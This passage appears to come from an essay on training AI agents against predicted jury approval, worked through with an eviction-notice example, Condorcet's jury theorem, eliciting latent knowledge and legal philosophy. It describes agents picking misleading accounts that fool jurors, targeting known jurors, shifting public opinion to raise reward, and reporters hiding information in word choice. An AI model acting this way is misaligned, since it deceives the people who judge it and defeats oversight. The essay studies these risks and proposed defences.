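The two advocates also need equal resources. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a side that makes 37 factual claims would beat one that makes 12, even if the shorter case were better. The developer can give both sides the same model and word limit, and let both search the log. Rebuttals should come before the vote. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of misleading conversations, but a correction made after the vote would not change the jury's verdict.

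No defence of this kind is likely to catch every misleading candidate, and the more candidates the agent compares, the more likely it is to pick one that the defence missed. If an opposing advocate exposes nine out of ten misleading candidates, the share of candidates that fool the jury falls from one in 50 to one in 500. The best of 100 candidates then misleads the jury 18% of the time instead of 87%, but the best of 1,000 misleads it 86% of the time.

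**A jury fixed in advance.** If the reward comes from a predictor trained only on earlier verdicts, the agent can't raise it by shifting public opinion. Choosing the jurors beforehand is weaker protection, because they could still see the assistant's arguments before they vote, and an agent that learned who they were could target them. The developer can freeze the predictor during each round of training and collect new verdicts between rounds. This keeps the standard fairly current, but an agent that cared about its reward in later rounds would again have a reason to change people's minds. Comparing the verdicts of people who use the assistant with those of similar people who don't would give some warning of such influence.

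A rule of **no contact** between jurors and the model is hard to enforce, because jurors have phones and may use the same model at home. Organisers could ask them not to discuss the case with a chatbot, and could provide a separate adviser instead and record its conversations. Even an honest adviser can tilt the result, so the developer could copy the design used by Herdagdelen and colleagues, giving some groups an adviser that leans towards the landlord and others one that leans towards the tenant. A large difference in approval between the groups would mean that the advisers were deciding the case more than the jurors were.

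**Rejection without extra reward.** The developer can use predicted approval only to reject actions below a threshold, and choose among the rest on other grounds. An action with 90% predicted approval then has no advantage over one with 75%, provided both pass. Suppose the agent has 100 candidates, of which 98 are honest and two misleading, and half of the honest ones and both misleading ones pass. If the agent picks at random from the 51 that pass, it takes a misleading one about 4% of the time, compared with 87% when it picks the candidate with the highest predicted approval from 100 random ones.

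The threshold has to be low enough for honest actions to reach. If only one honest candidate in 100 passed, about two thirds of the passing candidates would be misleading. Rewarding the agent for passing during training would also bring back part of the problem, because the agent would learn to get bad actions over the threshold by any means that worked.

A real assistant also won't choose at random among the actions that pass. It will prefer the ones that best serve the landlord, and if the landlord wants the tenant out quickly, those may be the actions that pass only with a misleading account. If such actions always served the landlord best, the assistant would choose one whenever one was available, which is again 87% of the time with 100 random candidates. The threshold therefore works best with a neutral account and an opposing advocate, which make these actions less likely to pass.

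## When the predicted verdict is correct but the jury is wrong

Suppose the jurors read a fair account of the eviction case, nobody manipulates them, and the predictor correctly forecasts that they will approve of sending the notice without comment. Sending it could still be wrong, because the jurors may have misunderstood the facts, or understood them and cared too little about the tenant.

### Three kinds of error

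A forecast can differ from the right answer for three reasons:

| Error | In the eviction case | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor error: the forecast differs from the jury's verdict | The predictor forecasts approval, but the jury would object | More verdicts to train on |
| Panel error: the jury's verdict differs from the informed population's | The jury approves, but most adults would object after the same briefing and discussion | Larger panels and better recruitment |
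| Public error: the informed population is wrong | Most adults would approve after the briefing and discussion, but sending the notice silently is wrong | Better information, or a standard other than approval |

Audits detect predictor error, and giving the same case to several juries reveals panel noise, which causes much of panel error. Neither method detects public error, because to detect it the developer would need some other way of knowing the right answer.

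Suppose the predictor matches the jury in 90% of cases, the jury is right in 85%, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, the forecast is right if it matches a correct verdict or fails to match an incorrect one:

$$0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.15 = 0.78$$

Perfect prediction would raise the share of forecasts that are right about the case only to 85%. Improving the jury's accuracy from 85% to 95% without changing the predictor would raise that share to 86%. If juries were right only 40% of the time on some class of cases, better prediction would do harm, because the forecasts would be right 42% of the time with the imperfect predictor and 40% with a perfect one.

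The predictor's mistakes could also be related to the jury's. If the predictor missed the verdict only when the jury was wrong, its forecasts would be right 95% of the time. If it missed only when the jury was right, they would be right 75% of the time. So a predictor could in principle do better than the jury it imitates. But an audit would count each improvement on the jury as a mistake, and further training would remove it.

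### When majorities find the right answer

The jurors must decide some factual questions, such as how long the tenant has to respond to the notice or whether a week's delay would harm the landlord. A famous argument for trusting a jury on such questions comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than its individual members.

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each juror independently picks the correct one with probability $p$. For an odd number of jurors $n$, the majority is right with probability

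$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as the jury grows. If $p$ is below one half, it falls towards 0:

| Chance that each juror is right | 11 jurors | 101 jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

People can easily do worse than a coin toss on a question where the obvious answer is wrong. Many jurors might assume that a tenant who receives an eviction notice has to leave at once, when in many places the notice only begins a legal process. If 60% of the public believes this and the briefing doesn't correct it, a panel of 101 will almost certainly get the question wrong. A larger panel would be even more likely to get it wrong, because its majority is more likely to match the public's.

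Shared misinformation makes large juries less reliable even when jurors are usually right. Suppose one briefing in five contains a serious mistake. Each juror is right 70% of the time after a sound briefing and 20% of the time after a faulty one, so the average is still 60%. A majority of 11 jurors is then right 74% of the time, almost the same as if they erred independently. But a majority of 101 jurors is right only 80% of the time instead of 98%, and adding more jurors wouldn't help, because most of them are wrong whenever the briefing is faulty.

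Holding several juries doesn't expose the problem if they all read the same briefing. Their verdicts will agree, and the developer may take that as a sign of accuracy. Having separate teams write the briefings helps, since they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Discussion also helps if one juror knows the law and tells the others, and participants in deliberative polls do learn facts. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the better-informed juror will persuade the others.

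### How often real juries are right

Researchers can't easily measure the accuracy of criminal juries, because in most trials nobody knows for certain whether the defendant was guilty, but they can compare the jury's verdict with the judge's opinion. For their 1966 study of 3,576 American criminal trials, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked each judge how they would have decided without a jury. With each hung jury counted as half a conviction and half an acquittal, the judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials. The jury was more lenient in 19% and the judge in 3%.

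That doesn't mean juries were right 78% of the time, since the judge may be the one who was wrong. But the agreement rate does set a limit. When a judge and a jury disagree about guilt, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, at best both are. If they agree in a share $A$ of cases, their average accuracy is therefore at most

$$A + \frac{1-A}{2} = \frac{1+A}{2}$$

With 78% agreement, the limit is 89%.

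In 2007, the statistician Bruce Spencer applied this kind of reasoning to a newer set of fewer than 300 trials from four parts of the United States, in which judges and juries had agreed 77% of the time. He estimated that the juries were right in no more than 87% of the cases, and warned that the cases were not a representative sample. Using a more detailed model that needed stronger assumptions, he estimated that a jury had about a 25% chance of convicting an innocent defendant and about a 14% chance of acquitting a guilty one.

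Juries could be much less accurate than 87%, because a judge and a jury see the same evidence and can make the same mistake. If they agree in 77% of cases, but a lying witness fools both of them in 20% of cases, their average accuracy is only about 69%. An AI developer who compares a jury with a panel of experts faces the same difficulty, because their agreement is reassuring only if the two don't rely on the same faulty briefing.

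A developer also can't use the criminal figures to estimate how often an AI jury will be right. The evidence and the questions are different, and Kalven and Zeisel attributed many of the disagreements partly to jurors' opinions of the law or the defendant. A jury that acquits because it thinks a law is too harsh hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything. Whether it is mistaken depends on whether jurors should be judging the law.

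### A model that reports what the jury would believe

A different problem arises when the AI has information that the jurors lack. Suppose 80% of jurors approve of the notice because the landlord's ledger shows three months of unpaid rent. The assistant has also processed the landlord's bank statements, and its internal calculations reflect that the tenant paid every month into an old account. Only 5% of jurors would approve if they knew this.

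A predictor trained to forecast verdicts should predict 80% approval, even if it has access to everything the assistant has processed. A prediction of 5% would be closer to what the jurors would think if they knew the truth, but it would count as a large error in an audit. This gap can arise without anyone deceiving the jury, unlike when an agent learns to write flattering accounts.

Alignment researchers know this problem from work on "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report information it has but people can't check. Their usual example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault monitored by a camera. The AI has learned to predict in detail what happens in the vault. Its developers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where they think they know the answer.

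The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) contrast two reporters that such training could produce, each asked whether a diamond is still in a vault. A direct translator answers from the AI's internal model of the vault. A human simulator answers as a person looking at the camera image would. While the camera is reliable, both give the same answers, so training can't distinguish them. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

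For the vault's owner, a human simulator is the outcome to avoid, but a jury predictor is one by design. It works well when jurors' beliefs are accurate. The more often the AI has information that the jurors lack, the more often their verdict will be wrong even when the AI predicts it perfectly.

The natural remedy is to tell the jury everything the AI knows, but even a complete log might not do that. It would show that the assistant had opened the bank statements, but not necessarily that the assistant had connected the payments with the missing rent, and it might run to thousands of pages. The developer would need a reporter to extract that conclusion, and the reporter might be a human simulator too.

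The center received 197 proposals for training a direct translator and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It found possible counterexamples even to the prizewinning approaches. Here are three of the ideas, and how each could fail:

- Reward reporters whose answers change when the world changes but the camera image doesn't. A human simulator can't see such changes, so its answers stay the same. But a dishonest reporter could make its answers vary by choosing at random among the stories that fit the image.
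- Reward reporters whose answers help another AI with some task, such as predicting the first AI's internal state. True answers should be more useful than random ones. But the reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or use questions that people can't check as a code.
- Penalise sudden changes. Imagine a series of thefts in which the thief puts up the fake picture faster each time, until on the tenth attempt the camera misses it. A direct translator treats the ninth and tenth thefts alike, while a human simulator abruptly changes its answer. But this works only if similar events have similar representations inside the AI. If the AI stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change to the sentence and a large one to its meaning.

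These counterexamples show what could go wrong in bad cases, and a real model may be easier to train. One approach compresses the AI's internal state before passing it to the reporter. The Alignment Research Center expected that in practice this reporter would do something like direct translation in some places and something like human imitation in others, which would still leave a developer unsure which answers to trust.

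The developer can test for this problem in cases where the truth is known, by planting facts in practice cases, such as the misdirected rent payments, and giving each case to two juries. One jury gets the ordinary briefing, and the other also learns the planted fact. If 80% of the uninformed jury approves but only 5% of the informed jury does, a predictor that sees the full record and still forecasts 80% is modelling the uninformed jury. Training it on the informed jury's verdicts would teach it to take such facts into account. But this covers only facts the developer knew to plant, and the hardest cases are those where only the AI has noticed anything.

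### Whether a moral verdict can be wrong

When jurors know all the facts and still disagree with somebody, it is less clear what would make them wrong. In 1971, the philosopher John Rawls contrasted gambling with criminal trials. If people place a series of fair bets, whatever distribution of money results is fair, because there is no separate standard for who should have won. A criminal trial does have a separate standard, which is whether the defendant committed the crime, so even a trial that follows every rule can convict the wrong person.

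If moral verdicts are like fair bets, an informed and fairly chosen public can't be wrong about whether the assistant should send the notice, because its approval makes the action acceptable. The developer then has to worry only about predictor error and panel error, not public error, at least on questions of value. This position has some appeal for manners and house style. If nearly everyone, after thinking it over, finds it rude for software to comment on their letters, it is hard to see what further fact could make it polite.

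The view that "right" means whatever the public would approve has odd consequences in other cases. Two countries' publics might reach opposite verdicts on the same notice, and a country might change its mind next year. Someone who holds this view can accept that the right answer differs by place and time. But the view also implies that a dissenter who says "the public is wrong about this" misunderstands what "wrong" means, when the dissenter seems to be starting an ordinary moral argument.

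If moral verdicts are like verdicts in criminal trials, there is a truth that the jury can miss, and its approval is at most evidence of that truth. Condorcet's theorem could then apply to moral questions. If 101 independent jurors were each right 60% of the time, the majority would almost always be right, and if they were each right 40% of the time, it would almost always be wrong. Nobody can check which figure is closer to jurors' actual accuracy, so a developer who rejects a verdict as morally mistaken is in practice replacing the public's opinion with the company's.

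The political philosopher David Estlund defended an intermediate position in 2008. He argued that voters can miss the correct answer, but a suitable procedure still gives their decision authority. On this view, people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict even if they think it is wrong, and they are free to go on thinking so. Fairness alone can't explain this, because a coin toss is perfectly fair and nobody thinks it should settle criminal trials or laws. Estlund argued that the procedure must also tend to do better than chance, and that this must be clear from every reasonable point of view.

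A company that used a real jury could honestly say, "We don't know that the verdict is right, but it came from a process that you have reason to accept, and you can argue for changing it." That claim is weaker when a model has only predicted the verdict. Even if a model could predict criminal verdicts with 99% accuracy, the police couldn't imprison someone because it predicted a conviction. A verdict's authority comes partly from the trial, where the defendant can answer the evidence. The landlord and the tenant get no such hearing when a model predicts the verdict.

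### Past majorities as a test

These positions can be tested on a historical case. Gallup found that 4% of American adults approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Imagine that an assistant in 1958 had offered to help an interracial couple plan their wedding, and that a developer had trained it on the verdicts of representative juries.

Approval in 1958 would have had to rise by 46 points to reach a majority. Deliberation might have changed many minds, since poll respondents had heard no balanced briefing and hadn't talked to the couples concerned. But even the striking shift in Dallas, where Republican support for accepting fewer refugees fell, was only 31 points. The organisers of a 1958 panel would also have chosen the experts and written the briefing, and they would probably have shared many of the public's assumptions.

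A jury in 1958 would very likely have objected, so an accurate predictor would have taught the assistant to refuse. Anyone who thinks the public's verdict makes an action right has to say that refusing would have been right at the time. They could reply that only an ideally informed public counts, but then the real jury's verdict no longer settles the matter. They could also say we call the earlier verdict wrong only because we judge it by our own standards. That explains why we reject it, but it treats the change since 1958 as a change in taste rather than an improvement.

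Under Estlund's position, we can call the verdict wrong. We also have a reason to doubt the verdict's authority, since the couple could reasonably deny that a public with such prejudices was better than a coin toss at judging their marriage. The view that juries can miss a moral truth gives the simplest description of the case, but it doesn't give a developer in 1958 a way to discover that the jury missed one.

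The example shows that accurately predicting an informed majority's opinion can mean predicting a serious moral error. Some of today's majorities are probably making such errors too, and people disagree about which ones. The example doesn't show that philosophers, judges or AI companies would have done better. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld the forced sterilisation of a woman whom Virginia considered "feeble-minded", with only one justice dissenting.

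### Law as a prediction of what courts will do

Lawyers have long argued about whether correctly predicting a decision is the same as getting it right. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes told law students in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that "the object of our study, then, is prediction". People want to know when they risk facing the power of the state, so they pay lawyers to forecast what judges will do. *The Descending Trail*, a law review article on the speech's centenary, quotes in full the passage in which Holmes defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". Holmes advised students who wanted to see the law clearly to look at it as a bad man would, caring only about the material consequences.

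An agent trained on predicted approval is in the same position as Holmes's bad man. Its reward depends on what jurors would decide, and their reasons matter only insofar as they help predict that decision.

This account suits a lawyer advising a client, but not the judge who has to decide the case. First Things' *What Is Law?* objects that a good judge facing a disputed question gets no help from being told that the law is a prediction of how that judge will rule. Pomona College's course notes *Legal realism* also remark that it would be odd for judges to decide cases by trying to predict their own decisions. A lower court could try to predict what a higher one will do, but the highest court has no higher court to predict.

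The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart developed this objection in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), with an example from sport. Players can keep score without an official by applying the scoring rule themselves. If they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, the rule stays the same, and the scorer's job is to apply it. An honest scorer can still record a run by mistake when the batsman never moved. Hart's point is that the run counts because the ruling is final, but the ruling is still wrong.

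A player who disputes the run is applying the rule, not making a failed prediction about the scorer. The scorer applies the same rule but also has the official power to settle the result. But in a game that Hart calls "scorer's discretion", the only rule would be that the score is whatever the scorer says, so a player could only predict the scorer's decision, and the scorer could never be wrong.

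Jurors who judge whether an AI's conduct is acceptable have to apply a standard, as a scorer does. If the organisers told them to approve whatever a jury would approve, they would have nothing to base a verdict on. So however accurate a predictor becomes, it depends on people who judge the conduct rather than predict a verdict.

Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a country where human legislators write the laws and a state-run language model called Judge.AI both decides cases and gives advisory opinions beforehand. If the model is consistent, its advisory opinions will predict its rulings almost perfectly, but that accuracy doesn't show that it reads the statutes correctly. A company that replaced real jury verdicts with predicted ones, and trained each new predictor on the last one's output, would have something close to scorer's discretion.

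Holmes's side can reasonably reply that judges may sincerely believe they are interpreting the law while other things drive their decisions. Pomona College notes this in discussing the legal realists, who thought that rules explain less of what judges do than judges suppose. Hart also accepted that rules have borderline cases, where people can only predict what a court will decide. The eviction notice is one of these cases, since "avoid bad surprises" doesn't settle it. A forecast of the jury may be the best guidance available there, even if it isn't what "acceptable" means.

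### When irrelevant details predict the verdict

If jurors sometimes respond to things that shouldn't matter, an accurate predictor has to respond to them too. The New Digest's *AI and The Ordinance of Reason* describes a model of US Supreme Court decisions that uses the emotional tone and status of legal briefs as well as their content. It concedes that the Court arguably shouldn't consider tone or status, and argues that building them into the model amounts to legislating that briefs with tone and status ought to win.

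A jury predictor could likewise learn that jurors approve more often when the landlord writes politely, even if the debt, the timing and the tenant's situation are the same. Removing that pattern would make its forecasts less accurate but might improve its advice.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) describes a method that could expose such patterns. Researchers at the University of Washington collect difficult cases, ask experts which details matter, and have a language model write versions that differ in those details, such as a person's age. Members of the public then judge the AI's responses to these versions. When Caputo wrote, the researchers had not yet trained a model on the results. A developer could vary the landlord's tone in the same way. If predicted approval rose from 46% to 58% for a polite landlord, the developer could show a new jury both figures and ask whether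 politeness should count.

Caputo argues more broadly that AI models resemble judges. Both use past decisions (precedents or training data) to settle cases that nobody foresaw, and both are powerful decision-makers that people try to predict and constrain. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher whom Caputo discusses, thought that a good judge finds interpretations that fit earlier decisions, then chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light. A jury predictor is trained only to fit earlier verdicts, so it has no step for checking whether those verdicts were unjust.

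Dworkin also thought that judges should mostly respect majority opinion but give it much less weight when basic rights are at stake. Caputo suggests giving AI models similar higher-order principles, including protection for minorities, and criticises *Collective Constitutional AI* for letting the majority decide. This is a little unfair, because the project required support from both opinion groups, but the criticism applies fully to a jury that votes by simple majority. With a principle that protects minorities, the assistant of 1958 might have helped the couple whatever the jury thought.

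The people who write the principles and decide when they apply can still share the majority's prejudices. Existing law is one possible source of principles. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) argues that statutes and court decisions already contain well-developed solutions to alignment problems, in a form that machines can learn from. Requiring the AI to follow the law would rule out some things that a jury might approve, such as an illegal eviction. But the notice in our example is lawful, and laws have contained the same moral errors as public opinion, such as the bans on interracial marriage that many American states still had in 1958.

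### Leaving the facts to experts

One response to jurors' mistakes is to have experts estimate what will happen and jurors decide what matters. For the eviction notice, a housing researcher might estimate the chance that a tenant who gets a notice just before a holiday becomes homeless. The jury would decide how high that chance has to be before the assistant should raise the timing with the landlord.

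Suppose the jury sets the limit at 5% and the experts estimate the risk at 2%. The assistant may send the notice without comment. If better data later put the risk at 10%, the answer changes without a new jury. The developer can also check the risk estimate against what happens to real tenants, which is impossible for a verdict that mixes facts and values. If the assistant knows this tenant has nowhere to go, it can raise the estimate for this case, provided it reports what it knows.

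The division between experts and jurors is hard to maintain. Someone has to decide which risks the experts should estimate, and leaving out the effect on the tenant's children would be a value judgment presented as a technical one. Estimating the risk of "serious harm" also requires judging what counts as serious, as well as predicting what will happen. Experts can all make the same mistake, just as jurors can. Jurors may also object to the notice regardless of its consequences, for example because they think it cruel to send such a letter just before a holiday.

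Asking jurors for the highest risk they would accept, as well as a verdict, takes little extra effort. It shows whether they objected because they overestimated the risk, which better information can correct, or because they found even a small risk unacceptable, which better information won't change.

### Idealising the jurors

Another response is to predict what the jurors would think if they were better judges. The most ambitious version is coherent extrapolated volition, the distant goal that Leike mentioned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed it in 2004 for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act on those wishes where they converge and hold back where they conflict.

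Idealising the jurors would deal with the 1958 case if white Americans who knew more and had lived among Black neighbours would have dropped their objection. It would also deal with the case of the misdirected rent, because the jurors would know about the bank statements. It starts from the public's values, so the developer doesn't have to supply a moral theory.

The main drawback of predicting an idealised jury's verdict is that nobody can audit the prediction. Suppose a real jury gives the notice 80% approval, and the model predicts that idealised jurors would give it only 30%. The model may have found something that the jurors would recognise after long reflection, or it may have made a mistake. No idealised jury exists to check the prediction against, and the usual audit would favour the 80%. An AI with its own aims could exploit this uncertainty by presenting whatever it preferred as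 what the public would want on reflection.

The description of the ideal also leaves choices open. A juror might reach a different conclusion depending on whether they hear the tenants' or the landlords' arguments first, and requiring jurors to know more doesn't settle the order. Jurors may also differ in "the people they wish they were", since one may wish to be more devout and another less. If they reach different conclusions after reflection, the AI has no common answer to act on. Whoever specifies the idealisation therefore has a lot of influence over the result.

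The developer can test milder versions. A few juries could spend two weeks on a case instead of a weekend, with more experts and fuller access to the AI's records. If approval falls from 60% in the first survey to 45% after a weekend and 40% after two weeks, a predictor that forecasts the two-week result from the shorter deliberations has learned something about how reflection changes opinion. The developer can check each forecast against the actual verdicts of other two-week juries, though this won't show what people would think after a century of moral progress.

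### Using the jury only as a veto

If the agent uses predicted approval only to reject actions, it has less reason to impress jurors, and jurors' mistakes can also do less damage. The agent would choose its actions based on the law and the landlord's instructions, and a predicted verdict could only block them.

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong. Assume that a jury judges right and wrong actions equally well, with 85% accuracy, and that a predictor matching it 90% of the time is right in 78% of cases, as in the earlier example:

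| | Actions that go ahead | Of these, wrong | Right actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 0 |
| Veto by predicted verdicts | 724 | 22 (3%) | 198 |
| Veto by perfectly predicted verdicts | 780 | 15 (2%) | 135 |

Even with the imperfect predictor, the veto stops 78 of the 100 wrong actions, a large improvement for a jury that is wrong about one case in seven. The veto helps because a wrong action has to get past two checks, but this depends on the checks failing in different cases. If the agent and the jury both rely on the landlord's faulty ledger, the jury will approve the notices it should have stopped.

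The veto also blocks 198 acceptable actions, more than one in five. And blocking an action isn't always the safe choice. A veto in 1958 would have stopped the assistant from helping the couple, so it offers no protection when the jury is wrong to object. It works best when a harmless alternative is available. For the eviction notice, a wrong veto would mean that the assistant asks the landlord an unnecessary one-line question.
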